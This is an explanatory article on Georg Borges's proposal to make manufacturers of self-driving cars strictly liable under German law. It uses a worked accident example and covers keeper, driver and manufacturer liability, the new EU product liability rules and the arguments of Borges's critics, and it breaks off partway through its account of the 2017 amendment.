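# Georg Borges on who should pay for accidents caused by self-driving cars in German law

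## Who pays after a car accident in Germany, and why does self-driving raise the question again?

Georg Borges is professor of civil law and legal informatics at Saarland University. In 2016 he proposed that the manufacturer of a self-driving car should be strictly liable for the accidents the car causes, so that victims would not have to show that anyone had been careless. The proposal starts from German road accident law, which goes back to 1909. Under that law, the person who keeps the car is liable whether or not anybody drove badly, so an insurer normally pays the victim of an ordinary accident, and the manufacturer is seldom involved.

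Borges was a judge at the Higher Regional Court of Hamm from 2012 to 2015 and belonged to the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, according to *Prof. Dr. Georg Borges*, a biographical note from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. His main text on cars is *Haftung für selbstfahrende Autos* (2016) ("Liability for self-driving cars"), a nine-page article in the journal *Computer und Recht*. He has also written on autonomous systems in general.

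### Fault-based and strict liability

Suppose a woman in Cologne lends her car to her adult son, and he knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist's medical bills, lost earnings and ruined bicycle come to €80,000.

The general rule, in § 823 of the Civil Code (BGB), is that anyone who unlawfully injures another person or damages their property, intentionally or carelessly, must compensate them. This fault-based liability applies to everyone, including pedestrians and cyclists, and the claimant has to prove the fault. Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*) is an exception the legislature makes for particular sources of danger, such as motor vehicles. Whoever runs the source of danger pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. For cars, the exception dates from § 7 of an Act of 3 May 1909. Von Gadow's *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung* ("The taming of the automobile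 by strict liability") analyses how the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, applied it.

E-scooters show what a victim loses without strict liability. Vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h are exempt from it, and in May 2026, when the federal government proposed ending the exemption for e-scooters, a pedestrian hit by one could rely only on § 823. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), the government's bill, explains the difficulty. The insurance plate on a rented scooter identifies the rental company but not the rider, and the company has rarely been careless. The victim may claim directly from the scooter's insurer, but the insurer owes nothing until the victim proves that the rider, whom nobody can find, was at fault. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026, according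 to its *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026).

Compulsory insurance covers liability, so it pays a victim only if somebody is liable.

Besides the problem of proof, the German government gives two reasons for putting the risk on the keeper. The first is that it is fair for the person who benefits from an activity to also carry its risk. The second is economic. A rental company that has to pay for every accident will put another scooter on the street only if the extra benefit exceeds the extra expected cost of accidents and of preventing them. Strict liability therefore affects how many vehicles are in use as well as how carefully people use them. The economic argument suits a fleet better than it suits the woman in Cologne, who owns one car and feels accident costs mainly through her insurance premium.

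### The keeper

The cyclist can turn first to the keeper (*Halter*), the person who uses the vehicle for their own account and has the power to decide how it is used. The keeper need not be the owner, so someone who leases a car can be its keeper. In the example, the keeper is the mother, who was at home at the time.

Her liability follows from § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), in the text published by the federal justice ministry. If the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property, the keeper must compensate the victim. The cyclist has to prove only her loss and its connection with the operation of the car. German lawyers speak of the car's operational risk (*Betriebsgefahr*). Gasser, Arzt and colleagues point out in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, a report for the Federal Highway Research Institute, that this risk includes both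 bad driving and technical failure. The mother is therefore liable even if the brakes failed and her son did nothing wrong.

The keeper has few defences. The main one is force majeure (*höhere Gewalt*), which Bezzenberger's *StVG-Schema* (2007) defines as an event wholly foreign to the operation of the vehicle that human insight and experience could neither foresee nor prevent. Brake failure does not qualify, since it comes from the vehicle itself. Keepers once had an easier defence, which was to show that even a very careful driver would not have avoided the accident. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2001) proposed to leave them only force majeure, as part of a package to improve the position of children in traffic accidents, and § 7 now follows that proposal. The older defence still applies under § 17, which governs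 how the keepers of several vehicles share a loss. Even there it fails if the accident resulted from a defect in the car or a failure of its equipment.

There are other limits:

- If someone takes the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's own fault made the unauthorised use possible. This does not help the mother, who handed over the keys.
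- A person who was helping to operate the car has no claim under § 7. The Universität Augsburg teaching outline on the subject names the driver as the main case, so the son could not use § 7 to claim for his own injuries.
- If the cyclist was partly to blame, her claim may shrink accordingly.
- For an ordinary car, liability ends at €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and at €1 million for property damage, with a higher ceiling for some commercial passenger transport. If the victims' claims together exceed the ceiling, each claim shrinks in proportion.

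The ceilings are one reason fault-based liability still matters on the road. § 16 of the Act preserves wider claims under other federal law, so a victim whose loss exceeds the ceiling can claim more by proving fault under § 823.

### The driver

The son is liable under § 18 of the Road Traffic Act, within the same ceilings as his mother. Unlike her, he can avoid liability by proving that he was not at fault. His liability is still based on fault, but the burden of proof is reversed, so the cyclist does not have to prove that the son was careless. If an expert finds that the brakes failed without warning, the son owes nothing under § 18, but his mother is still liable.

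The driver of an ordinary car is easy to identify. Stender-Vorwachs and Steege (2017), in *Facetten Automatisierten Fahrens*, cite the usual definition, the person who steers the vehicle at the moment of the accident and has actual control of the wheel. The driver is whoever accelerates, brakes and chooses the direction. Someone who has switched on cruise control or a lane-keeping assistant is still the driver, because they supervise the system and can override it at any time.

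### The manufacturer

If the brakes failed because of a mistake at the factory, the cyclist can also claim from the manufacturer on two legal bases. Under the Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG), the manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, and she does not have to prove fault. Under § 823, the manufacturer is liable if it was at fault in putting a defective product on the market. Gasser and colleagues observe that the two have become very similar in practice and that "defect" has the same meaning in both.

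Lawyers often call the first of these strict liability too, but it is much narrower than the keeper's liability. The mother pays because her car hurt someone while it was in operation, whereas the manufacturer pays only if the car was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The claimant has to prove both the defect and that it caused the harm. A cyclist who doesn't know how the braking system works would need expert evidence to do this.

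On 9 December 2026, a new Product Liability Act will replace the 1989 Act that was in force when Borges wrote. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the reform in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that the new Act expressly covers software and AI systems. According to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the old Act will still govern products that came onto the market on or before 8 December 2026. That includes the cars now on German roads.

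The new Act still requires a defect. Under the bill behind it, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the manufacturer is liable for harm "durch den Fehler eines Produkts" (through the defect of a product). The manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have detected the defect given the state of science and technology at the relevant time. The bill does help claimants with proof, through rules on the disclosure of evidence and legal presumptions, which the government justifies by the growing complexity of products.

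### Insurance and recourse

In practice the cyclist will probably write to an insurance company. Nearly every car on a German road must have liability insurance, which covers both the keeper and the driver. Under § 115 of the Insurance Contract Act (VVG), she can claim directly from the insurer, which is jointly liable with the keeper and the driver. She may demand the whole €80,000 from any one of them, but can collect it only once. If the car was uninsured, or drove off and could not be identified, she can claim from a compensation fund called Verkehrsopferhilfe.

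European law protects this arrangement. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas explain in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability* that under the EU's Motor Insurance Directive, an insurer may not make the victim bear an excess or refuse to pay her because the driver had no licence. The insurer must pay first and may then try to recover the money from the driver.

That second step is called recourse, a claim by someone who has paid the victim against another person who is also liable. If a factory defect caused the brake failure, for example, the mother's insurer pays the cyclist and may then seek the money from the carmaker. How much it gets back depends on the circumstances, above all on which side mainly caused the harm, and § 15 of the Bundesregierung's product liability bill contains a rule to this effect. Under product liability law, the insurer can recover from the manufacturer only if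 the car was defective, so the difficulty of proving a defect passes from the cyclist to the insurer. The insurer can better afford an expert but will still consider whether €80,000 justifies the dispute.

This largely explains why claims against manufacturers have mattered so little. The cyclist has no reason to prove a defect when she can get the same money from the keeper's insurer without proving one. In its e-scooter bill, the German federal government says the keeper's liability is of paramount importance in practice. Most accidents also involve no defect. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, citing the US road safety agency, attribute 94 per cent of serious accidents to human error. They note that liability has rested with the driver, and only exceptionally with the manufacturer, because the driver was in full control. A victim would mainly need to claim against the manufacturer where the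 loss exceeds the keeper's liability ceiling and no driver was at fault, or where the victim is the driver and has no claim under § 7.

### When nobody is steering

Automation weakens the assumption that a human is in control, to a degree that depends on the system. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. Up to level 2, the human watches the road and supervises whatever the car does by itself. The important line for liability is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the system does all the driving under the conditions it was designed for, but a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it or fails. At level 4, the system also handles its own failures, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop, so it needs no standby driver under those conditions. Level 5 works the same way but is not limited to particular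 conditions.

The labels can be confusing because SAE calls level 4 "high automation" and level 5 "full automation", whereas the German legislation of 2017 uses "highly or fully automated" for cars whose driver must stay ready to take over.

If the car in Cologne is instead a level 4 car, and the son sits in the back seat with no means of intervening, his mother is still liable. Gasser and colleagues reason that a keeper who puts an automated car on the road still brings the risk of a motor vehicle into traffic, and § 7 applies regardless of who or what was steering. The son has done nothing that resembles driving. Stender-Vorwachs and Steege conclude that such a passenger is no longer the driver under § 18, and that the manufacturer takes his place as "driver" in the legal sense. They cite page 277 of Borges's article for the opposite view.

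The cyclist can still get her €80,000 from the mother's insurer. But the mother had no influence on how the car behaved at the junction, and the company that designed its behaviour pays only if someone proves a defect. Borges asks who should bear the loss when no human was steering.

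## Where does Borges see a gap when the car drives itself?

Borges sees a gap in the manufacturer's liability, which still depends on a defect or a breach of duty even though the manufacturer now decides how the car drives.

Suppose the level 4 car in Cologne is taking the son home. It turns right at a junction and hits the cyclist, who was riding straight on and had priority. The recorded data show that the car never braked. Experts examine the software but cannot establish why it misread the junction.

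### The keeper still pays

Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable if the operation of the car caused the injury. In the Heidelberg dissertation *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, Diestel argues that the operational risk would remain even if the driving system never made a mistake, because people who are not responsible for their actions, such as small children, can still cause a collision. A steering error is not force majeure, any more than brake failure is. Judging by the references in his later chapter, *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, Borges takes the same view of the keeper's liability on page 274 of the 2016 article. The cyclist therefore gets her €80,000 from the mother's insurer without having to know anything about software.

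A hacking attack could leave the cyclist worse off. If a hacker causes the crash in a way that nobody could have prevented, Diestel would normally treat the attack as force majeure. If the hacker takes control of the car for a longer period, that counts as unauthorised use. Either way, the mother is normally not liable, and the cyclist has to look for a hacker she will probably never identify, or blame the manufacturer for poor security.

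The keeper herself is also left out, because § 7 makes her liable to other people and she cannot owe compensation to herself. Suppose the mother was sitting next to her son and broke her arm. If he had been driving carelessly, she could have claimed from him under § 823 of the Civil Code. With no driver, she can claim only from the manufacturer, apart from any accident insurance of her own. This conclusion comes from the statute, not from Borges. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) has a separate section on protecting the injured keeper.

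The son may gain from automation, because as a passenger who only entered a destination, he probably has a claim under § 7 that a driver would not have.

### The driver drops out

The less the son has to do, the easier it is for him to prove his defence under § 18 of the Road Traffic Act that he was not at fault. With a level 2 system, he should have braked for the cyclist himself. At level 3, the dispute is over whether the system prompted him to take over and how quickly he reacted. At level 4, he has no driving task to neglect. Diestel concludes that § 18 does not apply to a car that never needs a human driver.

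According to Diestel, whoever orders the trip still has duties under § 823. They must check the car for obvious defects before it sets off, and must not interfere with the steering on the way or tamper with the system. They have no duty to supervise the driving, so the son did nothing wrong if he checked the car, got in and read a newspaper.

Diestel also expects a keeper, here the mother, to maintain the car's software as well as its hardware and to instruct the people who use it. He would apply § 831 of the Civil Code to her by analogy. Under that section, an employer is liable for harm that an employee unlawfully causes at work, unless the employer took care in choosing the employee. The analogy achieves little for a car, because the keeper chooses it only once, when she buys it, and a mother who bought an approved model has presumably chosen with care.

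If the cyclist's claim is for €80,000, it makes no difference to her that the driver is no longer liable. It would matter if she were paralysed and her losses exceeded the ceiling on the mother's strict liability. With no careless driver to pay the excess, she would have to claim it from the manufacturer.

### The manufacturer pays only for a defect

Both claims against the manufacturer usually depend on whether the product was defective, although § 823 formally requires a breach of the duty of care. Borges discusses the manufacturer's liability on page 275 of the 2016 article, which his later chapter cites on autonomous vehicles.

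Courts have made fault easier to prove under § 823. Borges remarks in a footnote to the chapter (citing p. 278 of the article) that one could even call this liability strict, to the extent that the burden of proof is partly reversed. But a presumption of fault helps the cyclist only after she has shown that the product was defective.

Lawyers distinguish defects in manufacture, design and instructions. Diestel expects manufacturing defects in driving software to be rare, because the manufacturer copies the same program onto every car. Unless a sensor was faulty, the cyclist must therefore argue that the design is defective in every car of that model.

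### When is wrong behaviour a defect?

Borges took up this question in "AI systems and product liability", a paper for the 2021 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. In the later chapter he cites page 35 of that paper and contrasts it with the view of Friedrich Graf von Westphalen, a Cologne lawyer, that a system's misbehaviour is a product defect. For Borges, then, misbehaviour alone does not establish a defect.

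The legal standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect. In the chapter, Borges says this requires at least that an automated vehicle be able to obey the traffic rules. A model that regularly fails to give way to cyclists when turning right would not meet that minimum. It is harder to say the same of a model that gives way a million times and then fails once, because a single failure doesn't show that the car was unable to obey the rule.

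On von Westphalen's view, the cyclist would only have to prove that the car failed to give way, whatever the reason. This has some appeal, because a cyclist at a junction expects the car beside her to give way, however well the model performs on average. But it would make the manufacturer liable for practically every driving error. It is also hard to reconcile with a statute that bases liability on how much safety people may expect, since, as Diestel points out, nobody can demand a car that never has an accident.

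Lawyers disagree about how much safety is enough. Schwartz discusses standards that include comparisons with human drivers and with other products on the market, and a standard based on the system itself. Diestel considers a model safe enough in general if the manufacturer's fleet causes, on average, half the accident costs of cars driven by people. The highest road traffic authority would determine and check the threshold.

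Suppose cars driven by people each cause €400 of damage a year. A fleet of 10,000 self-driving cars that each cause €200 would pass, although the fleet would still cause €2 million of damage a year, which may include the cyclist's €80,000. Diestel therefore treats how safe an individual car must be in a particular situation as a separate question.

Whatever the standard, the cyclist has to prove that the car fell short of it and that this caused her injury. *Liability in the Age of AI* (2022) examines how the opacity of AI systems makes both hard to prove, and Delventhal (2025), in *Die Zukunft am Steuer*, attributes the problem to learning systems being "black boxes". The cyclist can prove her injury and, with the recorded data, that the car did not brake. But she cannot say what was wrong with the design, and the manufacturer holds the test results and reports of similar incidents.

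German courts sometimes let a claimant rely on the typical course of events (*Anscheinsbeweis*), and Schwartz examines whether that would help. But courts have little experience of what is typical for a new technology. Under the 1989 Act, the claimant will probably have no claim against the manufacturer if no one can explain the misreading.

### What the 2024 directive changes

The EU has since replaced the 1985 directive on which the German Act is based. In *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, Wagner (2025) calls the new Product Liability Directive a complete revision. Borges presented the new directive in *Die Haftung für Software und KI-Systeme nach der neuen Produkthaftungsrichtlinie*, published in the first 2025 issue of *Computer und Recht*.

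Germany is transposing the directive close to the deadline of 9 December. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, gave its opinion on the federal government's bill on 30 January 2026. PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) dates the first reading in the Bundestag to 4 March. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) lists the final vote, which the bill passed, on the agenda for 8 October, two months before the deadline. The rest of the example assumes that the mother's car is new enough to fall under the new Act.

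The new law settles an old dispute over whether software supplied without a physical carrier is a product. The dispute hardly mattered for a complete car, but it did for software suppliers and updates. The explanatory text published by the Bundestag treats software as a product however the provider supplies it. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that connected digital services count too. The directive's example is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If outdated data from such a service led the car to misread the junction, the manufacturer can now be liable for that as a defect.

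The relevant time for judging a defect also changes. Under the old Act, the manufacturer could argue that the car was sound when it came onto the market. The new law takes account of the control that manufacturers keep after the sale, for instance through updates, so this argument fails if a later update caused the misreading. Courts must also consider a system's ability to keep learning after the sale when they decide whether it is defective, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024).

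Kaufmann, in a presentation for the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists two further changes. A product that breaches European safety requirements is now defective, and the manufacturer's liability is no longer capped. The cap was €85 million for all injuries caused by the same defect, far above any single cyclist's losses, so removing it matters mainly if one software error injures a great many people.

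The rules on evidence matter most when nobody can explain the accident. Ebert (2025), in *EU Product Liability Directive*, a presentation by a lawyer at the reinsurer Munich Re, sets them out. If the cyclist presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of industry and commerce, criticised this part of the bill in its *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) under the heading of procedural fairness. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

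- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence.
- The cyclist shows that the car breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

The third case looks promising for her, but the manufacturer will dispute that the malfunction was obvious. The directive's standard example is a glass bottle that explodes. A car that steers into a cyclist in clear daylight may be nearly as clear a case. But if she was hidden behind a van until the last second, the car may have been working as designed when it hit her.

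Another presumption fits her problem better. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Instead of finding the fault in the software, an expert could point to similar incidents with the same model, or to tests in which it failed to detect cyclists.

### What remains of the gap

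All these presumptions are rebuttable, and they don't settle what counts as a defect. Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything and proves that the model gives way far more reliably than human drivers do, but can't explain what happened at this junction. Von Westphalen would still consider the car defective. Borges holds that wrong behaviour alone doesn't make a car defective, and if he is right, the manufacturer may well win. Nicolas expects that the courts will have to decide when a software error gives rise to a claim.

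*Product Liability in the Age of AI* finds significant limits in any defect-based approach to liability for AI systems. A study published by the European Parliament (2025) is blunter, with a section on victims' compensation titled "the failure of the PLD" (the Product Liability Directive).

The cyclist already has her €80,000, so the dispute over the defect matters mainly to the mother's insurer when it tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. The directive also allows claims by those who have taken over the victim's rights, so the new rules on evidence should help the insurer too. If the manufacturer rebuts the presumption, the insurer bears the cost and passes it on to keepers through premiums.

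The mother depends far more on proving a defect, because she has no other liability claim for her broken arm. Even if she proves a defect, product liability will not pay for the damage to the car itself.

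## Why does Borges want the manufacturer to be strictly liable, and do the objections succeed?

Borges wants the manufacturer to be strictly liable because it controls how a self-driving car behaves in traffic. His critics object that victims can already claim compensation from the keeper's insurer, which can recover the money from the manufacturer. This objection succeeds only if the car had a provable defect, because otherwise the insurer has no claim against the manufacturer.

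### The 2016 proposal

Later works cite the 2016 article by page, and their references show how Borges argues:

1. Liability without fault belongs with whoever can control the risk. In his later chapter, *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, he cites page 278 of the article for control as a "leading idea" behind such liability.
2. In a self-driving car, control lies largely with the manufacturer. The keeper decides whether the car makes a trip, but the manufacturer's software decides when it brakes.
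3. The manufacturer should therefore be strictly liable under road traffic law. Diestel cites pages 279 and 280 for this conclusion and compares the liability to the keeper's under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act.

The manufacturer would be liable in addition to the keeper. Schwartz cites page 278 for the view that the victim can still claim from the keeper. The cyclist in Cologne could demand her €80,000 from either the mother's insurer or the manufacturer without having to prove a defect.

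Another way to hold the manufacturer liable would be to treat it as the driver, as the lawyer Paul Schrader proposed in 2015. This would help victims little, because a driver can escape liability by proving that they were not at fault. On Schrader's version, the manufacturer would escape liability if nobody could have foreseen the error given the state of science and technology. Citing page 277 of Borges's article, Schwartz adds that a driver's liability presupposes someone who acts in the situation, whereas a keeper can be liable while at home. A company that finished its software months before the crash is more like the keeper.

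Hey, who wrote a book on the subject in 2019, drafted a possible version of such a law. His § 7a would make the manufacturer liable whenever the operation of an autonomous vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. Force majeure would be a defence, as it is for the keeper. If the manufacturer and the keeper were both liable, they would divide the loss under the rule that now applies between the keepers of several vehicles.

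Borges may have meant something narrower. Schwartz cites page 279 for the view that the manufacturer is not responsible for the general operating risk, which includes accidents that happen even though the car works as it should. If a child runs into the road and no car could have stopped in time, the child could claim from the manufacturer under Hey's draft, but only from the keeper if the keeper still bears the general operating risk. The narrower version fits the argument from control better, since the manufacturer has no control over children. But it requires someone to decide whether the driving system caused the accident, a question that doesn't arise for the victim under § 7.

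### Why product liability is not enough for him

Borges wants what he calls causal liability (*Kausalhaftung*), under which the claimant has to show only that the source of danger caused the harm. In *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, he notes that the Federal Court of Justice used the term in a decision of October 1961. He also cites his 2016 article for the term, at page 274, where he discusses the keeper's liability.

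In the notes to the chapter, "objective liability" appears to be the wider term, covering any liability that does not depend on personal fault. Product liability is objective in this sense but not causal, because it still requires a defect. Under causal liability, it would be enough that the car in Cologne steered into the cyclist.

Making a defect easier to prove therefore does not give Borges the strict liability he wants. Some of his contemporaries proposed that courts presume a defect whenever a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule. Schwartz regards changes to the burden of proof as a milder remedy than strict liability, because the manufacturer can still defend itself with evidence. The presumptions in the new product liability law are similar, since the manufacturer can rebut them.

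### From cars to autonomous systems in general

Borges extended the idea beyond cars in *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für autonome Systeme* ("The legal framework for autonomous systems", 2018), an article in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*. In *Liability for Autonomous Systems* (2022), he cites that article for causal liability (p. 980) and throughout his discussion of who should bear it (pp. 981 and 982).

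The chapter covers any autonomous system and starts with the operator, who for a car is normally the keeper. Borges wants causal liability for the operator, and also for the producer if the producer, "instead of the operator", plays the central role in controlling the risk.

Borges also looks at liability for animals in German, French, English and American law, which helps to explain why the operator comes first. Under § 833 of the Civil Code, the owner of a pet dog pays if it bites someone, however carefully they trained it. An autonomous system resembles a dog in that its keeper cannot predict everything it will do. But a breeder has little influence on what a dog does years later, whereas the producer of a driving system designed its behaviour and can still change it with an update. This difference is a reason to make the producer liable too, even though the law on animals does not make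 the breeder liable.

The condition mostly extends Borges's 2016 view by turning his reason for car manufacturers' liability into a test for every system. The mother in Cologne bought a finished car and cannot alter its software, so the manufacturer has the central role and the result is the same as before. But if a robotaxi company buys ordinary cars, fits its own driving system and monitors the fleet, it has the central role. The company that built the cars would then have no causal liability, though it would still be liable for defects.

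For some cars the test makes the proposal narrower, or at least less certain. Under the 2016 rule the manufacturer is liable, but under the later one the parties could dispute who had the central role, for instance where the carmaker supplies the software, a fleet company chooses the routes and a third firm provides the maps. If victims had to settle that dispute in court, they would lose much of the simplicity that makes § 7 useful. The legislature could avoid this by deciding in advance who has the central role for each type of system.

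### Does liability have to follow control?

Strict liability can rest on reasons other than control, and Borges himself lists two German authors, Blaschczok and Köndgen, who dispute control's importance. Gless and Janal (2016), in *Hochautomatisiertes und autonomes Autofahren*, justify the keeper's liability by benefit as well as control. The keeper gains from using the car and decides when to use it, even when the car drives itself. They add that someone must answer for worn parts and poor maintenance, which neither the manufacturer nor a software company can prevent.

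Borges can accept all of this, because he wants to keep the keeper's liability. The harder question is whether the manufacturer should share it. Schwartz, though a critic, agrees with much of the case for this. He finds it acceptable to hold keepers strictly liable even though they have no influence on the steering, as long as they or their insurers can recover from the manufacturer after a system error. He also rejects Lutz's argument that responsibility should stay with the keeper because the keeper decides how much the car drives. Schwartz replies that if an algorithm fails to recognise another road user, the accident has a specific cause in the software, which only the manufacturer can remove.

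Lutz's point still has some force. A car that drives 100,000 kilometres a year has more chances to misread a junction than one that drives 5,000. If the manufacturer adds the cost of accidents to the purchase price, both buyers pay the same, whereas an insurance premium can reflect mileage. This difference would shrink if manufacturers charged for the driving system by use, and Gless and Janal think regular payments for it are possible.

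Schwartz accepts that the manufacturer is in the best position to prevent errors, but he opposes making it strictly liable. He believes that supporters of strict liability exaggerate the gap in product liability. They expect cars that keep learning while they drive, which he does not expect in the near future, and they assume that a manufacturer could escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability of such a system. In his view, a manufacturer that cannot rule out dangerous changes in a system's behaviour must not let it change in that way. This is a good reply to arguments based on self-learning software, but it doesn't address a car whose software never changes and which misreads one junction in a million.

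Schwartz's second objection is that the manufacturer no longer has a reason to make its cars especially safe if it has to pay even when they are as safe as people may expect.

According to the usual economic analysis, a strictly liable manufacturer still has an incentive to make its cars safer, because it avoids paying for each accident it prevents. Suppose a manufacturer's cars cause 100 accidents a year of €80,000 each, or €8 million in total, and an update costing €1 million would prevent half of them. A strictly liable manufacturer that installs the update saves €4 million a year in compensation. If the cars already meet the legal standard, a manufacturer liable only for defects saves nothing in compensation, although it may gain in reputation and sales.

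The defect rule can produce the same result if courts set the standard so high that a car without the update counts as defective. But to set that standard, courts would need to know what the update costs and how many accidents it prevents. Schwartz himself complains that uncertainty about the required level of safety weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Under causal liability, the manufacturer uses its own figures to weigh the cost of the update against the accidents it prevents.

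His remaining objection is that European law governs product liability, so Germany may not be free to impose stricter liability on manufacturers through its Road Traffic Act. According to Schwartz, Hey concedes this difficulty for his own draft. Borges could reply that liability for the risk of driving has a different basis from liability for a defect. But that reply is harder to make the narrower his proposal is and the more closely it ties liability to errors in the product.

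### Should the operator pay instead?

Gless and Janal also start from the shift in control, but they reach a different conclusion about who has it. They would add a new figure, the *Betreiber* or operator, to the driver, the keeper and the manufacturer. Unlike Borges in his chapter, they use the word to mean the person who takes legal and technical responsibility for keeping the driving system working, above all by obtaining and processing external data and keeping it up to date.

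A carmaker can be the operator if it continues to run the system after the sale, and so can an independent software company. A manufacturer that sells a finished product and takes on no further duties is not an operator, and neither is a firm that only writes updates or supplies data about the weather and road surface.

In *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, Borges cites page 574 of their article as favouring comprehensive strict liability for an "undefined" operator. That is a little unfair, since they define the term on page 562, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is difficult while nobody knows how companies will build and sell the cars.

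Their proposal ties liability more closely to control than the 2016 proposal does. If outdated map data sends the car into the cyclist, the company that runs the data service could have prevented the accident, but the manufacturer perhaps could not. Their proposal also suits a market in which carmakers buy driving systems from technology companies.

Borges could reply in two ways. First, a victim can read the manufacturer's name on the car but may not know who runs its data service. Second, much of the car's behaviour depends on decisions made before the sale, such as which sensors to fit. A manufacturer that sold the car and then stopped supporting it would not be an operator, even though nobody else would have had more influence on how the car drives.

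If a carmaker runs its own system, both proposals make the same company liable. Where they differ, the condition in Borges's chapter brings him closer to Gless and Janal, because it also depends on who controls the risk in practice.

Other writers would rather spread the cost. Some propose a fund to which keepers, manufacturers and possibly the state contribute. Others would make the car itself a legal person with its own money. Gless and Janal object that the car's money would lie idle and that a human would still have to sign its insurance contract. Schwartz rejects both ideas because a manufacturer that pays a fixed contribution gains little from making its cars safer.

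### Can insurers recover the money anyway?

The case for leaving the law alone depends mainly on recourse. Borges's chapter cites von Bodungen and Hoffmann for the view that the existing rules suffice, and Sosnitza for the view that changes are not necessarily required. Diestel lists Sosnitza as leaving open whether manufacturers should be strictly liable. Armbrüster is less clearly an opponent. Diestel and Schwartz cite him for the view that the keeper remains liable and for the expectation that more of the burden will move to manufacturers.

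The best-known defence of the existing system comes from the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner. Schwartz cites Wagner's paper *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (2019, first published in 2017) for the point that the keeper bears the cost of accidents in any case. If the keeper's insurer pays, premiums rise, and if the manufacturer pays, the car becomes more expensive. In the example with 100,000 cars, the €8 million comes to €80 per car each year either way. The choice of who is liable therefore cannot make the distribution of costs fairer and matters only for prevention.

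Diestel adds that liability should still centre on the keeper, because victims then always have somebody solvent to claim from. The keeper's motor insurer and the manufacturer's liability insurer can settle the manufacturer's share later. Both are professionals, so the difficulties that would defeat an injured cyclist largely even out between them. On this view, recourse already makes the manufacturer bear its share of the cost, so separate strict liability is unnecessary.

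Whether an insurer sues depends on what it can expect to gain. Suppose a lawsuit over the €80,000 requires software experts and costs a total of €40,000, which the loser pays. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the insurer can expect to recover €24,000 on average and lose €28,000 in costs, so it will not sue. Its chance of winning must be better than one in three. If the same model has caused fifty similar accidents, one expert report may serve for all of them. If that reduces the cost to €5,000 per claim, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough.

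Diestel's argument is therefore strongest for recurring errors and for large insurers that can recognise the pattern. After a single unexplained accident, the motor insurer will often do better to pay the claim and not pursue the matter further. The two insurance companies could also avoid lawsuits by agreeing on fixed shares in advance.

If the car met the required standard, an insurer recovers nothing from the manufacturer, however well equipped the insurer is. Borges's reform would change the result in exactly these cases, so recourse under the present law cannot replace it. His critics have to argue that the manufacturer should not pay for such accidents, as Schwartz does when he assigns the general operating risk to the keeper.

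Strict liability would not end disputes between insurers. If the keeper and the manufacturer were both liable, their insurers would still have to divide the loss, and the manufacturer would look for worn tyres or a dirty sensor. But it is easier to inspect a car for such faults than to decide how safe its software should have been.

### Who bears the cyclist's loss?

In each version of the accident, the mother's insurer can pay the cyclist her €80,000 first. The table shows who would probably bear most of the loss after recourse, assuming the manufacturer sold a finished car and a separate company runs its driving system.

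| Cause of the accident | Present law | Operator liability, following Gless and Janal | Manufacturer liability, following Borges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proven defect in the original software | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and operator, in shares | Manufacturer |
| A misreading that nobody can explain, in a car that met the required standard | Mother's insurer | Operator | Manufacturer |
| Brakes that the mother failed to maintain | Mother's insurer | Mother's insurer | Mother's insurer |

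The cyclist receives the same amount under every rule. The choice of rule matters more for the mother with the broken arm, because recourse between insurers does not compensate her. If the manufacturer were liable on the model of § 7, she could probably claim without proving a defect, although the manufacturer might argue for a deduction because she, as keeper, is responsible for part of the car's operating risk.

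## Did the laws of 2017 and 2021 do what Borges asked for?

Neither law made the manufacturer strictly liable. The keeper remains liable under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, and the liability ceilings are twice as high for automated cars. The 2017 amendment covers cars whose driver must stay ready to take over, and it keeps that person liable as the driver. The 2021 law permits cars without a driver and introduces a supervisor who can intervene from outside. It comes closer to what Borges has written about the approval of such cars.

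### A driver who may look away

The 2017 amendment, in force since 21 June of that year, added §§ 1a and 1b to the Road Traffic Act. § 1a permits a highly or fully automated driving function (level 3) if the driver uses it as intended. The car's equipment must be able to:

1. control the car once the driver has activated it, including steering, accelerating and braking;
2. obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers;
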